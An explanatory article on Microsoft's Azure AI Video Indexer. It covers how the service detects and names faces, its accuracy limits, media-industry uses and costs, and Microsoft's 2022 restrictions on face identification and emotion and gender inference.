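# Azure AI Video Indexer and Microsoft's 2022 limits on face identification

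## What is Azure AI Video Indexer, and how does it put a name to a face?

Azure AI Video Indexer is a Microsoft service that makes recorded video and audio searchable. A customer uploads a file and gets back a timed record of who appears, what people say and what else is on screen. Microsoft built it mainly for recorded media and entertainment, where companies often own far more footage than their staff could watch. The service can put names to faces, but since June 2022 customers have needed Microsoft's approval to use that function.

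Microsoft calls each kind of information that the service extracts an *insight*. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Video Indexer insights*, more than 30 AI models produce them. The models find faces, people and their clothing, objects such as cars and laptops, written text, and the cuts between shots. They also transcribe the soundtrack, translate the transcript into more than 50 languages, tell the speakers apart and pick out noises such as laughter or sirens. Another model labels sentences of the transcript with emotions such as joy or anger. The service uses some insights to produce others. It infers the topic of a programme from the transcript, the on-screen text and any celebrities it has recognised, so a wrong name can also lead to a wrong topic. In an example from Microsoft's *Transparency note for Azure Video Indexer*, Freddie Mercury's appearance puts a moment of video under "Music".

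The service returns its results as JSON, a structured text format that other software can read. For each face, the JSON file includes an ID, a name if the service has found one, a thumbnail picture, and the start and end of every appearance. People who don't write code can browse the same results in a web portal, where selecting a face shows the share of the video in which that person appears and, for a celebrity, a biography. Developers can fetch the file through an API (a way for one program to call another) or embed Microsoft's player and insight panels in their own sites. A single upload can be up to 30 GB and six hours long. Microsoft raised the time limit from four hours in June 2024, according to its *Azure AI Video Indexer release notes*.

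Microsoft made Video Indexer generally available in 2018, renamed it Azure Video Analyzer for Media in April 2021, and went back to the Video Indexer name a year later. In 2024 the company shut down Azure Media Services, which had handled Video Indexer's encoding and streaming, and Video Indexer took over that work. A version that runs on a customer's own machines, connected to Microsoft's cloud through Azure Arc, became generally available in March 2025. In November 2025 Microsoft added a preview of live video analysis to that version, along with detectors that users define by describing an object in ordinary language. In January 2026 it extended these detectors to situations, such as hazards. The main product is still a tool for stored video, as Microsoft described it in August 2026.

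### Detection, verification and identification

People use "facial recognition" to mean several different operations. *Face detection* finds a human face in an image and returns a bounding box, the rectangle that marks where the face is. It doesn't distinguish one face from another, so to compare faces, software has to compute a *face template*, a set of numbers that represents a face's distinctive features. Microsoft states that nobody can reconstruct the original image from the template.

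*Face verification* compares two templates to check whether they belong to the same person, as when a banking app compares a selfie with the photo on an identity card. *Face identification* compares one template with many stored templates to find out whose face it is. Unlike verification, which tests a person's claim about who they are, identification needs no claim and can happen without the person's knowledge. Video Indexer names people by identification, using the Face API, Microsoft's general service for face analysis.

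### One news clip, step by step

In an invented example, a three-minute news report shows a government minister speaking at a podium, a reporter talking to the camera, and an aide crossing the back of the room for two seconds.

The face detector looks for faces in each frame. At 30 frames a second the clip has 5,400 frames, so the minister alone may account for thousands of boxes. The service then groups the boxes that seem to show the same face, and correct grouping would yield three groups for this clip. If the service puts two people in one group, both will get whatever name the group receives. In March 2025 a customer, eMAM IT, reported such an error on Microsoft's support forum (*Issue with Video Indexer Identifying Different People as the Same*, 2025). The moderator who replied suggested limits of the model, poor frames or similar features as possible causes.

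To name the faces, a celebrity model then compares each group as a whole with Microsoft's own collection of about one million well-known faces. Microsoft's *Video Indexer general availability and beyond* listed IMDb, Wikipedia and "top LinkedIn influencers" among the sources, so the collection covers far more than film stars, and the minister is quite likely in it. Outsiders can't easily check whether a particular face is included. An answer in *Azure video Indexer Face Recognition*, on Microsoft's Q&A support forum, calls the collection "a closed list" and advises customers to ask support. Anyone who wants a result removed from one of the public models can write to the support address with a reason, and the request may take a few weeks, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Video Indexer frequently asked questions*.

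The reporter is probably not famous enough for the celebrity collection. But the broadcaster may have built a *Person model*, its own collection of named faces, and if so the service searches that too. Each match produces a name and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The sample output in Microsoft's *Get face detection insights* lists Emily Tran with a score of 0.7855. A face that matches nothing gets a placeholder such as "Unknown1".

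The aide might not appear in the portal or the JSON file. Both include only face groups with a confidence above 0.5, and a face must also be on screen for at least four seconds or a tenth of the video. The aide's two seconds in a three-minute video meet neither time requirement. The service has still recorded the face, however, and the customer can retrieve every detected face, including those missing from the portal, from a separate file of raw results. Microsoft advises against using these raw files directly in production.

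### From the face to the body

A face search alone can't follow people who turn away from the camera, so a separate insight called *observed people* tracks bodies. It finds each person whose full upper body is visible and records their clothing (long sleeves, short trousers, a dress) and when they are on screen. The service then tries to match each tracked body to a face it has already found. If the face belongs to a known celebrity, the service gives the body that celebrity's name. An editor can search for a minister by name and find shots in which the face is barely visible, or search a football match for everyone in a red shirt.

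This link is a second guess that depends on the first, and it has its own confidence score. The sample in Microsoft's *Get observed people tracking and matched faces insights* lists four people, three of whom have no matching face. The fourth, in short sleeves and short trousers, matches a face with a confidence of only 0.3819. Another of the four is listed as wearing both long trousers and a skirt or dress, a mistake that Microsoft acknowledges can happen when the software can't see the body well.

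Players in the same uniform may also all receive the same ID. Microsoft warns of mismatches when different people occupy the same part of the frame within a short time. This happens often in news footage, when one speaker replaces another at a podium and the camera doesn't move.

### Training a Person model

A customer can add people to a Person model in two ways. The simpler way is to upload named photographs, an option Microsoft introduced in April 2019 so that organisations with picture archives could train a model before uploading any video. The other is to correct the results. An editor opens an indexed video, selects "Unknown1" and types the reporter's name. The service saves that name in the Person model and applies it to the same face in future uploads and, through a batch process that can take some time, in the customer's other videos. One edit can therefore relabel much of an archive,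 which makes the feature useful but also means that a wrong name can spread widely.

Each model holds up to a million people, and an account can have 50 models, perhaps one for each channel or sport. Microsoft doesn't share one customer's models with another.

More pictures of a person, preferably sharp ones from different angles, help the service recognise them. Microsoft's *Customize a person model in Azure AI Video Indexer* compares a person with 2 labelled images to a person with 24 and states that the service is more likely to recognise the second, but it doesn't give either probability. The portal also rates a model as poor, fair or good, but the rating depends on how many images the customer has labelled. It doesn't measure accuracy, so a "good" model may still make mistakes.

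In an unlabeled archive, the service can group unknown faces by similarity so that an editor can name a whole group at once. Microsoft's *How to use global face grouping (preview)* describes a version that works across all the videos in an account. It needs at least 50 good detections of unknown faces and handles up to 500,000. If there are more, it leaves out those from the oldest videos. It also skips faces that are blurred, heavily obstructed, or smaller than 50 pixels in width or height. Microsoft tells customers to remove stray faces from a group before naming it, since the faces in a named group become examples of what that person looks like.

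Since October 2022, customers have also been able to set the confidence level at which a Person model accepts a match. Raising the threshold produces fewer wrong names but leaves more people unnamed. A low threshold may suit an archive where a researcher checks every result.

### What a score of 0.82 means

Microsoft states in its Face API documentation that a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that two faces match. But in its note on Video Indexer, it explains a score of 0.82 as "an 82 percent certainty". If the service named the minister with that score, a reader of the note could easily conclude that 18 out of every 100 such names are wrong, which contradicts the Face API documentation.

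The Face API explanation is more careful. Microsoft's *Characteristics, limitations, and best practices for improving accuracy* says the score describes how similar two templates are. A blurred frame can lower the score even when the name is correct. Measuring an error rate requires a separate test, which involves running the service on faces that people have already identified and counting the wrong names. If 50 out of 1,000 names are wrong, the error rate on that test is 5%, whatever scores the software gave them.

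Microsoft publishes one table that lists, for a particular Face API model, the theoretical rate at which the software would wrongly match two different people at each threshold. The rate is one in 100,000 at 0.5, the Face API's default threshold, and falls tenfold with each further 0.1, to one in 100 million at 0.8. These rates are far below an 18% chance of error, but an editor still can't use them directly as the chance that a name is wrong, because they are rates per comparison, and naming one face can take a million comparisons.

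### Why searching a million faces is harder than checking one

Suppose, for illustration, that the software falsely matches two strangers once in every million comparisons, and that the comparisons are independent. A bank that checks one selfie against one identity card then has a one-in-a-million risk of a false match. When Video Indexer searches a collection of a million faces, it makes a million comparisons, each with that risk. The chance of no false matches is 0.999999 to the power of 1,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%.

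A false match doesn't always put a wrong name on screen, because if the minister is in the collection, the true match will normally score higher than a chance resemblance. People who aren't in the collection, including most passers-by in news footage, are at risk because any match for them is false.

A stricter threshold greatly reduces false matches. At the theoretical rate for a threshold of 0.8, a search of a million faces has about a 1% chance of a false match. But an archive holds many strangers, and after 100 such searches the chance of at least one false match is back to roughly 63%. These figures are only a rough guide to Video Indexer, because Microsoft drew up the table for the Face API and warns that real-life results may vary. Actual faces also aren't independent. Microsoft lists twins, family members and other lookalikes as people these systems struggle to tell apart.

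### Known weak points, and the missing error rate

Small faces are the most basic problem. The Face API can detect a face of 36 by 36 pixels, but Microsoft recommends at least 200 by 200 for good performance, with 100 pixels between the eyes. Cameras that are mounted high, point downwards or cover a wide area often capture too few pixels of each face. Microsoft also recommends no more than ten people in a frame, a limit that most crowd shots exceed. Faces should be turned no more than 35 degrees from the camera, whether up, down or to either side. Microsoft also lists strong backlighting, anything that covers an eye, extreme expressions and changes in facial hair among the conditions that can make recognition fail.

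Age deserves the most attention in an archive. Many years between the stored picture and the footage can cause errors, so a recent portrait of a politician may not match film from early in a long career. Children's faces change even faster. Microsoft also says it has not heavily tested the Face API on people under 18 or over 65, and many people in the news are over 65.

Microsoft gives no measured error rate in its transparency note for Video Indexer, so the note doesn't show how often the service gets a name wrong. The release notes report improvements, including 20% in face detection in May 2022 and 50% in the grouping of observed people in March 2023. These percentages can't be turned into an error rate without the starting point and the test behind them.

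Microsoft explains, for the Face API, that no single accuracy estimate would hold for every system because accuracy depends on the camera, the surroundings and the people who interpret the output. That is true, but Microsoft could still publish results for one well-described set of news footage. It instead recommends that customers collect their own labelled material, showing a varied range of people, and count the errors before they rely on the results. A broadcaster that skips this step won't know how many of the names are wrong, even though each name comes with a score.

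## What do media companies use it for?

A broadcaster may own thousands of hours of footage that nobody has catalogued in detail. *Bringing archives to life*, a 2024 article by Smith in a trade magazine that Microsoft supports, quotes Andy Beach, Microsoft's chief technology officer for media and entertainment, as saying that the most basic archives may record little more than programme titles. With only a title, an editor can't tell that a future prime minister walks through the background in the fourteenth minute.

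Media companies used to pay people to log what was in their footage. On *Big Brother*, a reality show that films its contestants around the clock, the production company Endemol Shine employed "banks of people typing in scene descriptions and time codes", its executive Lisa Perrin told IBC (2018), the broadcasting industry's convention. In *Introducing Video Indexer, a cloud service to unlock insights from your videos* (2017), Microsoft presented the service as a replacement for this work and said that a large library was impossible to log by hand.

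### Which jobs need a name for a face

Of the jobs media companies use it for, finding every appearance of a person depends most on identification. When a politician dies, a news desk may want every shot of her from 30 years of bulletins within the hour. If the celebrity collection or the broadcaster's own Person model includes her, an editor can search for her name. For people in a Person model, a preview feature from November 2023 also shows the highest confidence score in each video, so the editor can start with the videos most likely to show her. Searching the transcripts is a poor substitute, because people often say a politician's name while the newsreader is on screen.

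Even with Microsoft's approval, the service may not name the people in a video. In June 2024 a customer wrote on Microsoft Q&A that Microsoft had approved their account for face recognition, but that the service still labelled presidents and prime ministers "unknown".

Editors can mostly cut promos and trailers without knowing the names of the people on screen. The service divides a video into shots and scenes and picks out representative frames. Microsoft's *Azure Media Services’ new AI-powered innovation* (2019) announced labels for the type of shot, such as wide, close-up or indoor, so an editor can search for outdoor close-ups without knowing who is in them. Editors can then join the chosen clips in the portal, which accepts up to 10 source files, or through the API, which accepts up to 100. For a trailer about one actor, an editor can pick the right face from the thumbnails within a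 single film, but collecting the actor's scenes from a whole library requires the face to be linked to a name.

Captions and translation use the soundtrack and don't need faces. For an interview in two languages, the service can identify the language of each passage, transcribe it in that language and join the passages into one file. If a file has several audio streams, the service processes only the first. Broadcasters may therefore have to prepare their files beforehand, or commentary stored on the second stream will be missing from the transcript. Customers can also train the speech model on the pronunciation of unusual names. This helps with both captions and searching, since a search won't find a surname that the software has misspelled.

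Matching advertisements to the picture also works without names, although names can help a little with identifying topics. The service sorts a video's topics into several standard lists, including one from the Interactive Advertising Bureau, the trade body for online advertising. An advertiser could then place a cookware advertisement next to a cooking scene. Beach described a related use in Smith's article, in which a sports league searches a season of games for every appearance of a sponsor's logo, because sponsors often pay by the number of times viewers see it.

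For moderation, customers search speech, on-screen text and images for banned words and other unsuitable material, and mark programmes as suitable for children or for adults only. Microsoft also checks any video that a customer tries to make public. If the software flags possible explicit content, the video stays private unless a human reviewer clears it. Neither check depends on identifying the people in the video.

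### Blurring faces before release

A newsroom may need to hide the faces of witnesses, children or passers-by before it publishes a video. Microsoft's *Redact faces by using Azure AI Video Indexer API* states that a few minutes of footage with many faces can take hours to blur by hand. Video Indexer has offered automatic blurring since July 2023. Blurring needs only face detection, so customers other than US police departments can use it without Microsoft's approval for face identification.

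The customer indexes the video, then sends a blurring request through the API. The request can blur all faces, only selected ones, or all except selected ones. An editor who wants to hide everyone but a reporter in a street scene finds the reporter's face ID by looking through the thumbnails and excludes that ID from the blurring. This doesn't require the reporter's name. The service offers three strengths of blur as well as solid black boxes, and it saves the result as a new file, leaving the original unchanged.

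Blurring covers only the faces the detector finds, and Microsoft warns that it can miss a face because of the face's angle, a brief appearance or poor picture quality. A missed face leaves one shot out of an editor's search results, but it can expose a source in a blurred video, so somebody still has to watch the whole file before release.

Before Video Indexer could blur faces, Microsoft launched Azure Media Redactor, a face-blurring tool for newsrooms and public safety agencies (eWeek, 2016). In October 2022, Microsoft announced that it would shut the tool down to align its products with its new Responsible AI Standard, and that it had no replacement for the time being (*Azure Media Redactor retirement on September 14, 2023*, 2022). It added blurring to Video Indexer two months before the shutdown date.

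### Who has used it, and with what results

*Big Brother* is the best-documented case. Endemol Shine and Microsoft announced a cloud production system in November 2017, after a trial on the Spanish edition (Microsoft, 2017). The Italian edition adopted the system the next spring in a house with 106 cameras (World Screen, *Big Brother Italy to Use New Microsoft Technology*, 2018). In September 2018, Scott Bounds, who led Microsoft's work with the American media industry, said that Endemol Shine used Video Indexer's speech-to-text and facial recognition to index the show's footage, and that this saved "hours and hours of work" (SVG Europe, *IBC 2018 Reflections*, 2018).

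Face identification suits *Big Brother* unusually well because the house has a small, known cast, which makes false matches much less likely than in a celebrity search.

Neither company published a figure for the savings. Peter Salmon, Endemol Shine's chief creative officer, said the Italian production cost less and needed fewer camera operators for dull work, according to StreamTV Insider's *Endemol Shine’s tech bet on ‘Big Brother’ pays off*. But the new system also included voice recognition and remote editing, so his remark doesn't show how much face recognition saved by itself. It is also unclear how much of the system was Video Indexer, because a summary of Microsoft's case study, *Endemol Shine Group automates scene selection and accelerates Big Brother production*, credits the speech and face detection to Azure Media Analytics, another set of Microsoft tools.

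Banijay Entertainment (2025), the company now behind *Big Brother*, has since chosen a different supplier, Moments Lab, to index its catalogue.

Many editors use Video Indexer inside other software. Several makers of media asset managers, the programs companies use to store, search and retrieve footage, have added Video Indexer's results to their search pages. In its September 2018 launch announcement, Microsoft (2018) named Dalet and eMAM among them. Dalet used the results to suggest archive clips related to whatever an editor was working on. Microsoft also listed the Dutch broadcaster AVROTROS as a user but didn't describe how it used the service or how well the service worked.

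In Smith's 2024 article, the asset-management company IPV said that its product Curator used Video Indexer's metadata to find any archived clip "in seconds". This is a sales claim by IPV's chief revenue officer and is not supported by a test. Microsoft's *azure ai video indexer*, a collection of company blog posts, also names IPV as a customer of Content Understanding, a newer Microsoft service that describes video with generative AI.

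Viacom International Media Networks, a television company with a large cartoon library, supplied animated footage to help Microsoft build a model for recognizing cartoon characters, because software trained on human faces does badly on them. In 2019 a Viacom executive said the model would help creative teams find what they wanted instantly. Microsoft retired the model on March 1, 2023.

The most recent detailed account, Microsoft's *Accenture transforms video content management with Azure AI Video Indexer* (2025), describes a consulting firm with a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of unmanaged video. To find a recording from three weeks earlier, staff had to know its project number and ask the editor where the file was. Accenture estimated that tagging the collection by hand would take five or six full-time employees. Its new system processes 200 to 300 clips a week and recognises speakers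 with custom face models, for which Accenture seeks individual approval. The cost savings are only expected, since Accenture had just begun to fill the system. Microsoft also says the search is far more accurate than manual tagging could ever be, but it reports no comparison.

Tata Tele Business Services' *A Media and Entertainment Company Makes Every Video Smarter* reports that an unnamed client cut the cost of audio description, a spoken account of the picture for blind viewers, from 270,000 rupees per title to 5,400. The page states the reduction as 93%, but these prices give 98%. The project used several other AI services alongside Video Indexer.

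Little public information exists about how media companies use the service, and nearly all of it comes from Microsoft, its partners or its customers. None of these accounts reports how often the service named the right person.

### What 1,000 hours cost

Microsoft charges by the length of the footage. In February 2023, its list prices were $0.09 a minute for standard video analysis and $0.024 for standard audio analysis. At those prices, analyzing a 1,000-hour archive (60,000 minutes) would cost $5,400 for video and $1,440 for audio, or $6,840 in total. In February 2024 Microsoft introduced a charge of $0.01 a minute for encoding, which converts the files for playback. Encoding the same archive would add $600, and storage is extra.

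These prices may have changed, and large customers often negotiate their own. Microsoft's *Azure AI Video Indexer pricing* directs buyers to an online calculator and to the company's sales staff for a quote.

The choice of features affects the total cost more than small changes in price do. An archive that needs only transcripts, translations and captions could buy basic audio analysis, which cost $0.0126 a minute in 2023, or $756 for the same 1,000 hours. Face recognition requires at least the standard video package. The advanced packages, which include every model, cost $11,400 for those hours.

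For comparison, one person would need 25 working weeks of 40 hours just to watch 1,000 hours of footage at normal speed. If the software suggested 20 names per hour of footage and each took 15 seconds to check, an editor would still need about 83 hours, or roughly two working weeks, to check the whole archive. Microsoft counts a video with wrong names as successfully processed, so it bills for the video and doesn't refund the charge.

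A free trial covers up to 40 hours of footage, which is enough to test the captions fairly. It is less useful to a broadcaster that wants to count how often face identification gives the wrong name, because Microsoft's *Limited Access features of Azure AI Video Indexer* advises new customers to move to a paid account before they apply for that feature.

### Working without names

For an archive without Microsoft's approval, the service still detects faces but does not name them. Bellingcat, an organisation that investigates events using public sources, tried the service on one of its own training videos. Bellingcat's *Azure AI Video Indexer* reports that the tool can spot the same person at several points in a video, which helps with footage of protests, but that the researcher usually has to identify them. The service picked up the names Fraser, Laura and Afton, which the three presenters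 had said aloud. It also listed 30 keywords with their times and mistook a round logo for a clock.

Speech and on-screen text can partly replace face identification. Suppose a news report shows a caption with a scientist's name for five seconds. An editor can find those five seconds with a text search, then use the face group to find the scientist's other appearances in the same report. Vidispine, which makes media management software, sells a tool that automates the first step by attaching the names in captions to groups of faces.

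Staff can also rename a speaker in the transcript, which ties a name to particular lines, or add searchable tags to a video. A tag applies to the whole video, so an editor can't use it to find where in a two-hour debate a person appears.

The main loss is that a name no longer carries over from one video to the next. Microsoft restricts the Person model and, as part of the same set of features, the tool that groups unknown faces across an archive. An archive with 1,000 hours of three-minute news reports has 20,000 reports. A minister who appears in 500 of them will show up as 500 separate unknown people, and somebody has to recognise the minister each time. Captions and speech will identify the person in many of these cases, but an archive can identify people in silent footage with no on-screen text only if someone on the staff knows the face.

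## What did Microsoft restrict in 2022, and why?

On June 21, 2022, Microsoft announced that it was retiring tools for *attribute inference*, which guess a person's emotions, gender, age and similar traits from a face. It also required customers to apply for permission to use face identification, including in Video Indexer. Microsoft based both decisions on the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for building AI systems, which it published the same day.

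### The rules behind the decision

Microsoft had used a first version of the Standard internally since autumn 2019. In the second version, Microsoft (2022) divided principles such as fairness and accountability into goals, and each goal into numbered requirements for product teams.

A team starts with an impact assessment, which reviewers must approve before development begins. In Microsoft's template, the team explains how the system will solve its intended problem, then lists the people it affects and the possible benefits and harms to each. The team must update the assessment at least once a year, and whenever it adds an intended use or prepares for a new stage of release.

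The team also checks for two kinds of use that need extra care. A *Restricted Use* is subject to specific limits set by Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a filing with the OECD, defines a *Sensitive Use* as one that could significantly affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. Teams must report Sensitive Uses to the office and follow any requirements that result from its review. The Standard's goal on oversight doesn't list the restricted uses, so readers can't tell from it whether they include any face function.

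The most important part of the Standard for emotion detection is its "fit for purpose" goal, which requires systems to be "valid solutions for the problems they are designed to solve". Teams must document how well a model's output represents the concept it is meant to measure. For example, software that infers happiness from smiles would sometimes be wrong even if it detected every smile, because people also smile out of politeness.

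If the evidence doesn't support an intended use, the team has three options. It can close the gap, discontinue the system, or remove the use from its customer materials and warn existing customers.

The Standard also requires Microsoft to give customers evidence of a system's accuracy and its suitability for each intended use. Microsoft's note on Video Indexer gives no error rate for naming faces, so the company has not visibly met this requirement.

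### What changed in each product

Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022) listed the changes by product. One of these products, Computer Vision, is a general service for analysing images.

| Product | Retired | Gated (approval needed) | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face API | Inference of emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup | Face identification and face verification | Face detection, including head pose, glasses, blur and the position of facial features |
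| Computer Vision | None | Celebrity recognition | All other features |
| Video Indexer | None | Face identification and celebrity recognition | Face detection and all other features |

Microsoft immediately stopped offering attribute inference to new customers, while existing customers could use it until June 30, 2023. Existing users of the features that now required approval had until the same date to get it. Microsoft separately retired the Snapshot API, which customers had used to move biometric data from one Face API subscription to another.

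Some news reports confused the two kinds of limit. New customers could apply for access, and existing customers had a year to get approval, but SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft restricts access to controversial AI facial recognition technology* (2022) reported that new users would lose the facial recognition tools and that existing customers would have to stop using them by the end of the year. ETCentric's headline, *Microsoft Pulls AI Analysis Tool Azure Face from Public Use*, was also misleading, because face detection stayed open to everyone and identification stayed on sale to approved customers. Fortune (2022) correctly separated the end of emotion detection from the new application process. Microsoft had set the same final date for both changes, which probably added to the confusion.

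When Microsoft retired attribute inference, it made an exception for a limited set of accessibility tools, such as Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings to blind people. A blind user may want to know that the person across the table is smiling. Microsoft controls what Seeing AI does with that information, but not what developers do with it when they buy the same function through an API.

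### Two sets of reasons

Sarah Bird, who managed the product group, wrote in Microsoft's announcement that the application process would add a "layer of scrutiny" to how customers used face identification. Microsoft did not argue that the technology fails to work. In the company's other post that day, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, compared the new controls to those on Custom Neural Voice, a tool that imitates a real person's voice. Both tools have legitimate uses but can do serious harm because they work well.

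Rob Enderle, a technology analyst, objected in SiliconANGLE's report that government agencies would turn to defence contractors or foreign suppliers with weaker controls. Microsoft's restrictions can't prevent this, though they can stop its own software from contributing to the harm.

Microsoft did question whether emotion detection was valid. Bird cited privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions", and the difficulty of generalizing about how expressions relate to feelings across regions, demographic groups and uses. She added that customers could misuse any of the retired attributes to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

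Crampton said Microsoft was also dropping the gender tool because the tool sorted everyone into two genders, which was "not consistent with our values". Her comment appeared in a New York Times report, which Jordan News published as *Microsoft plans to eliminate face analysis tools in push for ‘responsible AI’* (2022).

In the same report, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, suggested that companies may find it easier to give up face analysis because some of it isn't worth much commercially. Microsoft couldn't say how many customers used the features it was retiring, so nobody outside the company can judge how much the decision cost it.

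The doubts about emotion explain only part of the list of retired attributes. Hair and makeup are visible in a photograph, and so is a smile if the software reports only the shape of the mouth, so the case for retiring these has to rest on the risk of misuse. That risk also better explains the exception for Seeing AI, because the doubts about reading emotion from faces apply equally to an accessibility app.

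### Can software read emotions from a face?

Microsoft's tool sorted faces into eight categories: anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, neutral, sadness and surprise. *Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) had reviewed the research on all of these except contempt and neutral. The review examined whether facial movements reveal emotions well enough for people or machines to read them, but it didn't test Microsoft's software.

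According to Northeastern University, where the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett works, the review covered adults in Western cities, infants and children, people blind from birth, and people in remote cultures. It found that the way people express an emotion varies considerably between cultures and situations, and even between people in the same situation. *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, a summary by the publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, reports the conclusion that one can't confidently infer happiness from a smile alone or anger from a scowl alone.

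Barrett said in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019) that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry and otherwise move their faces in different ways.

Suppose a camera records 1,000 moments and people are angry in 100 of them. At Barrett's rate, they scowl in 25 of those. If they also scowl in 5% of the other 900 moments, perhaps because they are concentrating, that adds 45 scowls. Software that treated every scowl as anger would be wrong 45 times out of 70. It would also miss 75 of the 100 angry moments, even if it detected every scowl.

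Later research has produced similar findings, with some exceptions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors who had posed in response to detailed scenarios. Volunteers rated how strongly each scenario evoked 13 kinds of emotion, and researchers coded the actors' facial movements. Only fear, happiness and surprise matched particular movements with even moderate consistency. Volunteers also judged the actors' emotions differently when they could read the scenario as well as see the face.

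The photographs were posed, so the study can't show how people look when they actually feel something. But posed expressions should, if anything, be easier to read than ordinary ones.

Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, describe the science as still disputed and argue that researchers should study the moving face together with the rest of the body. Future software might do better with video and context than with a single picture, but that doesn't justify a general-purpose service that labelled faces without information about the situation.

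The research therefore supports Microsoft's main argument about emotion. But the review appeared almost three years before Microsoft acted, which raises the question of why the company didn't act sooner.

### What the audits found about gender

For the gender classifier, by contrast, researchers tested Microsoft's own product. The Gender Shades audit, published in 2018, used official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The auditors chose these countries for a good balance of women and men and of lighter and darker skin. A dermatologist made the final decision on the skin-type labels. In April and May 2017, the auditors ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

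Microsoft's classifier had an overall error rate of 6.3%, the lowest of the three. But the average hid a large gap between groups:

| Group | Microsoft's error rate in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% |

The European pictures tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained some of this. The auditors therefore looked separately at the 437 South African politicians, whose pictures were comparable in quality to the European ones. All of Microsoft's errors in that group were on darker-skinned women.

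Bird wrote in her post that some errors first blamed on unfairness had turned out to come from dark or blurry images, though she acknowledged that poor images may be more common for some groups. The audit shows that better pictures don't always remove a gap, but it doesn't refute her, because it tested guessing gender and she was describing face matching.

Microsoft released a new version of its software within seven months of hearing about the results. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing*. Buolamwini had also worked on the original audit. The gap in error rates between Microsoft's best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to about 1.5, and its overall error rate by 5.7 points. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate. Amazon's software, which the first audit hadn't covered, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned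 women.

Raji and Buolamwini warned that software might do well on these photographs and worse on others. Even so, Microsoft had closed most of the measured gap four years before it retired the classifier, so unequal accuracy is unlikely to be the main reason for the decision. Crampton's objection to a two-gender system, which more training data can't resolve, fits the timing better.

Neither audit measured how well software names people, so neither gives an error rate for Video Indexer. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs on a closer task, face verification. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the program. An archive with footage from many countries should check its results separately for different groups.

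Microsoft cited neither the Barrett review nor Gender Shades in its two June 2022 announcements. Bird mentioned work with "internal and external researchers" without naming them. Microsoft's guide to the academic work that influenced the Standard also omits both, though Microsoft describes the list as far from complete. The company knew of Gender Shades, because it had mentioned the audit when it released the improved classifier in 2018. The research is consistent with the 2022 decision, but the public record doesn't show that the research caused it.

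### How a customer gets approval

Customers must apply through an intake form to use the gated features of Video Indexer. Microsoft accepts only customers who work directly with one of its account teams, whom it calls *managed customers*, and partners who do the same. A small archive that buys cloud services online and has no account team can't get approval in its own name, even if its project is harmless.

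Applicants choose a purpose from a fixed list, and approval covers only that purpose. Microsoft offers a feedback form to those whose purpose isn't listed. Under its rules for Video Indexer, Microsoft makes the final decision at its "sole discretion" and may ask customers to confirm their details again later. It promises to switch the features on within 10 days for those who qualify. Until then, the features stay off in every new paid account, and free trial accounts can't use them at all.

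Microsoft publishes one list of approved purposes in its note on Video Indexer and another in its note on the Face API. The table combines the two lists.

| Approved purpose | Sector | Video Indexer | Face API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a face in a media or entertainment archive and creating metadata | Commercial | Yes | Yes |
| Recognising celebrities in asset management systems, for accessibility, media or entertainment | Commercial | Yes | Not listed |
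| Identifying people in public media archives, to preserve or enrich them | Public | Yes | Yes |
| Helping police or court officials prosecute or defend a suspect who is already under arrest | Public | Yes | Yes, except to identify minors |
| Helping international organisations prosecute abuses of international criminal, human rights or humanitarian law | Public | Yes | Yes, except to identify minors |
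| Providing humanitarian aid, or identifying missing people, the dead or victims of crime | Public | Yes | Yes |
| Search and rescue | Public | Not listed | Yes |
| Responding to an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Public | Not listed | Yes |
| Checking that a real person is in front of the camera | Both | Not listed | Yes |
| Verifying identity before giving access to a service or place | Both | Not listed | Yes |
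| Letting people into buildings without a card or ticket | Both | Not listed | Yes |
| Personalising shared devices, with consent | Both | Not listed | Yes |
| Finding duplicate or blocked users | Commercial | Not listed | Yes |

A broadcaster's archive search easily fits the first purpose. The court purpose could let a defence team check whether an arrested client appears in footage of a riot, but it doesn't let police search for the name of an unknown rioter. A government authority must also have specifically authorised the work, in a place with a "fair and independent judiciary". Microsoft doesn't explain who decides whether a country's courts meet this condition, but presumably the company does, since it has sole discretion over approval. US police departments can't use the service for any of these purposes, because Microsoft has barred them from its facial recognition since 2020.

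Only the Face API note excludes minors, even though Video Indexer relies on the Face API to identify faces. A tribunal with video of child soldiers would need to ask Microsoft which rule applies.

It is also not entirely clear which features require Limited Access. In October 2022, Microsoft told users of Media Redactor, which it was retiring, to request Limited Access if they wanted to track observed people and match them to faces. But the current rules for Video Indexer require registration only for face identification and celebrity recognition.

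Approved customers also have continuing duties. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* requires them to provide "meaningful human oversight" and to set strong technical limits on their systems' inputs and outputs.

### Further changes in 2023

In April 2023, Microsoft let Video Indexer customers switch off models it considered sensitive, including those for face detection, observed people, emotions in the transcript, and labels for objects and actions (Microsoft, 2023). A company that wants only captions and on-screen text can therefore avoid collecting information about faces.

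At first the option worked only through the API and not with the advanced packages. Microsoft added it to the website a year later, according to its release notes. Unlike the gate, the option leaves the decision to the customer, and the sensitive models run by default.

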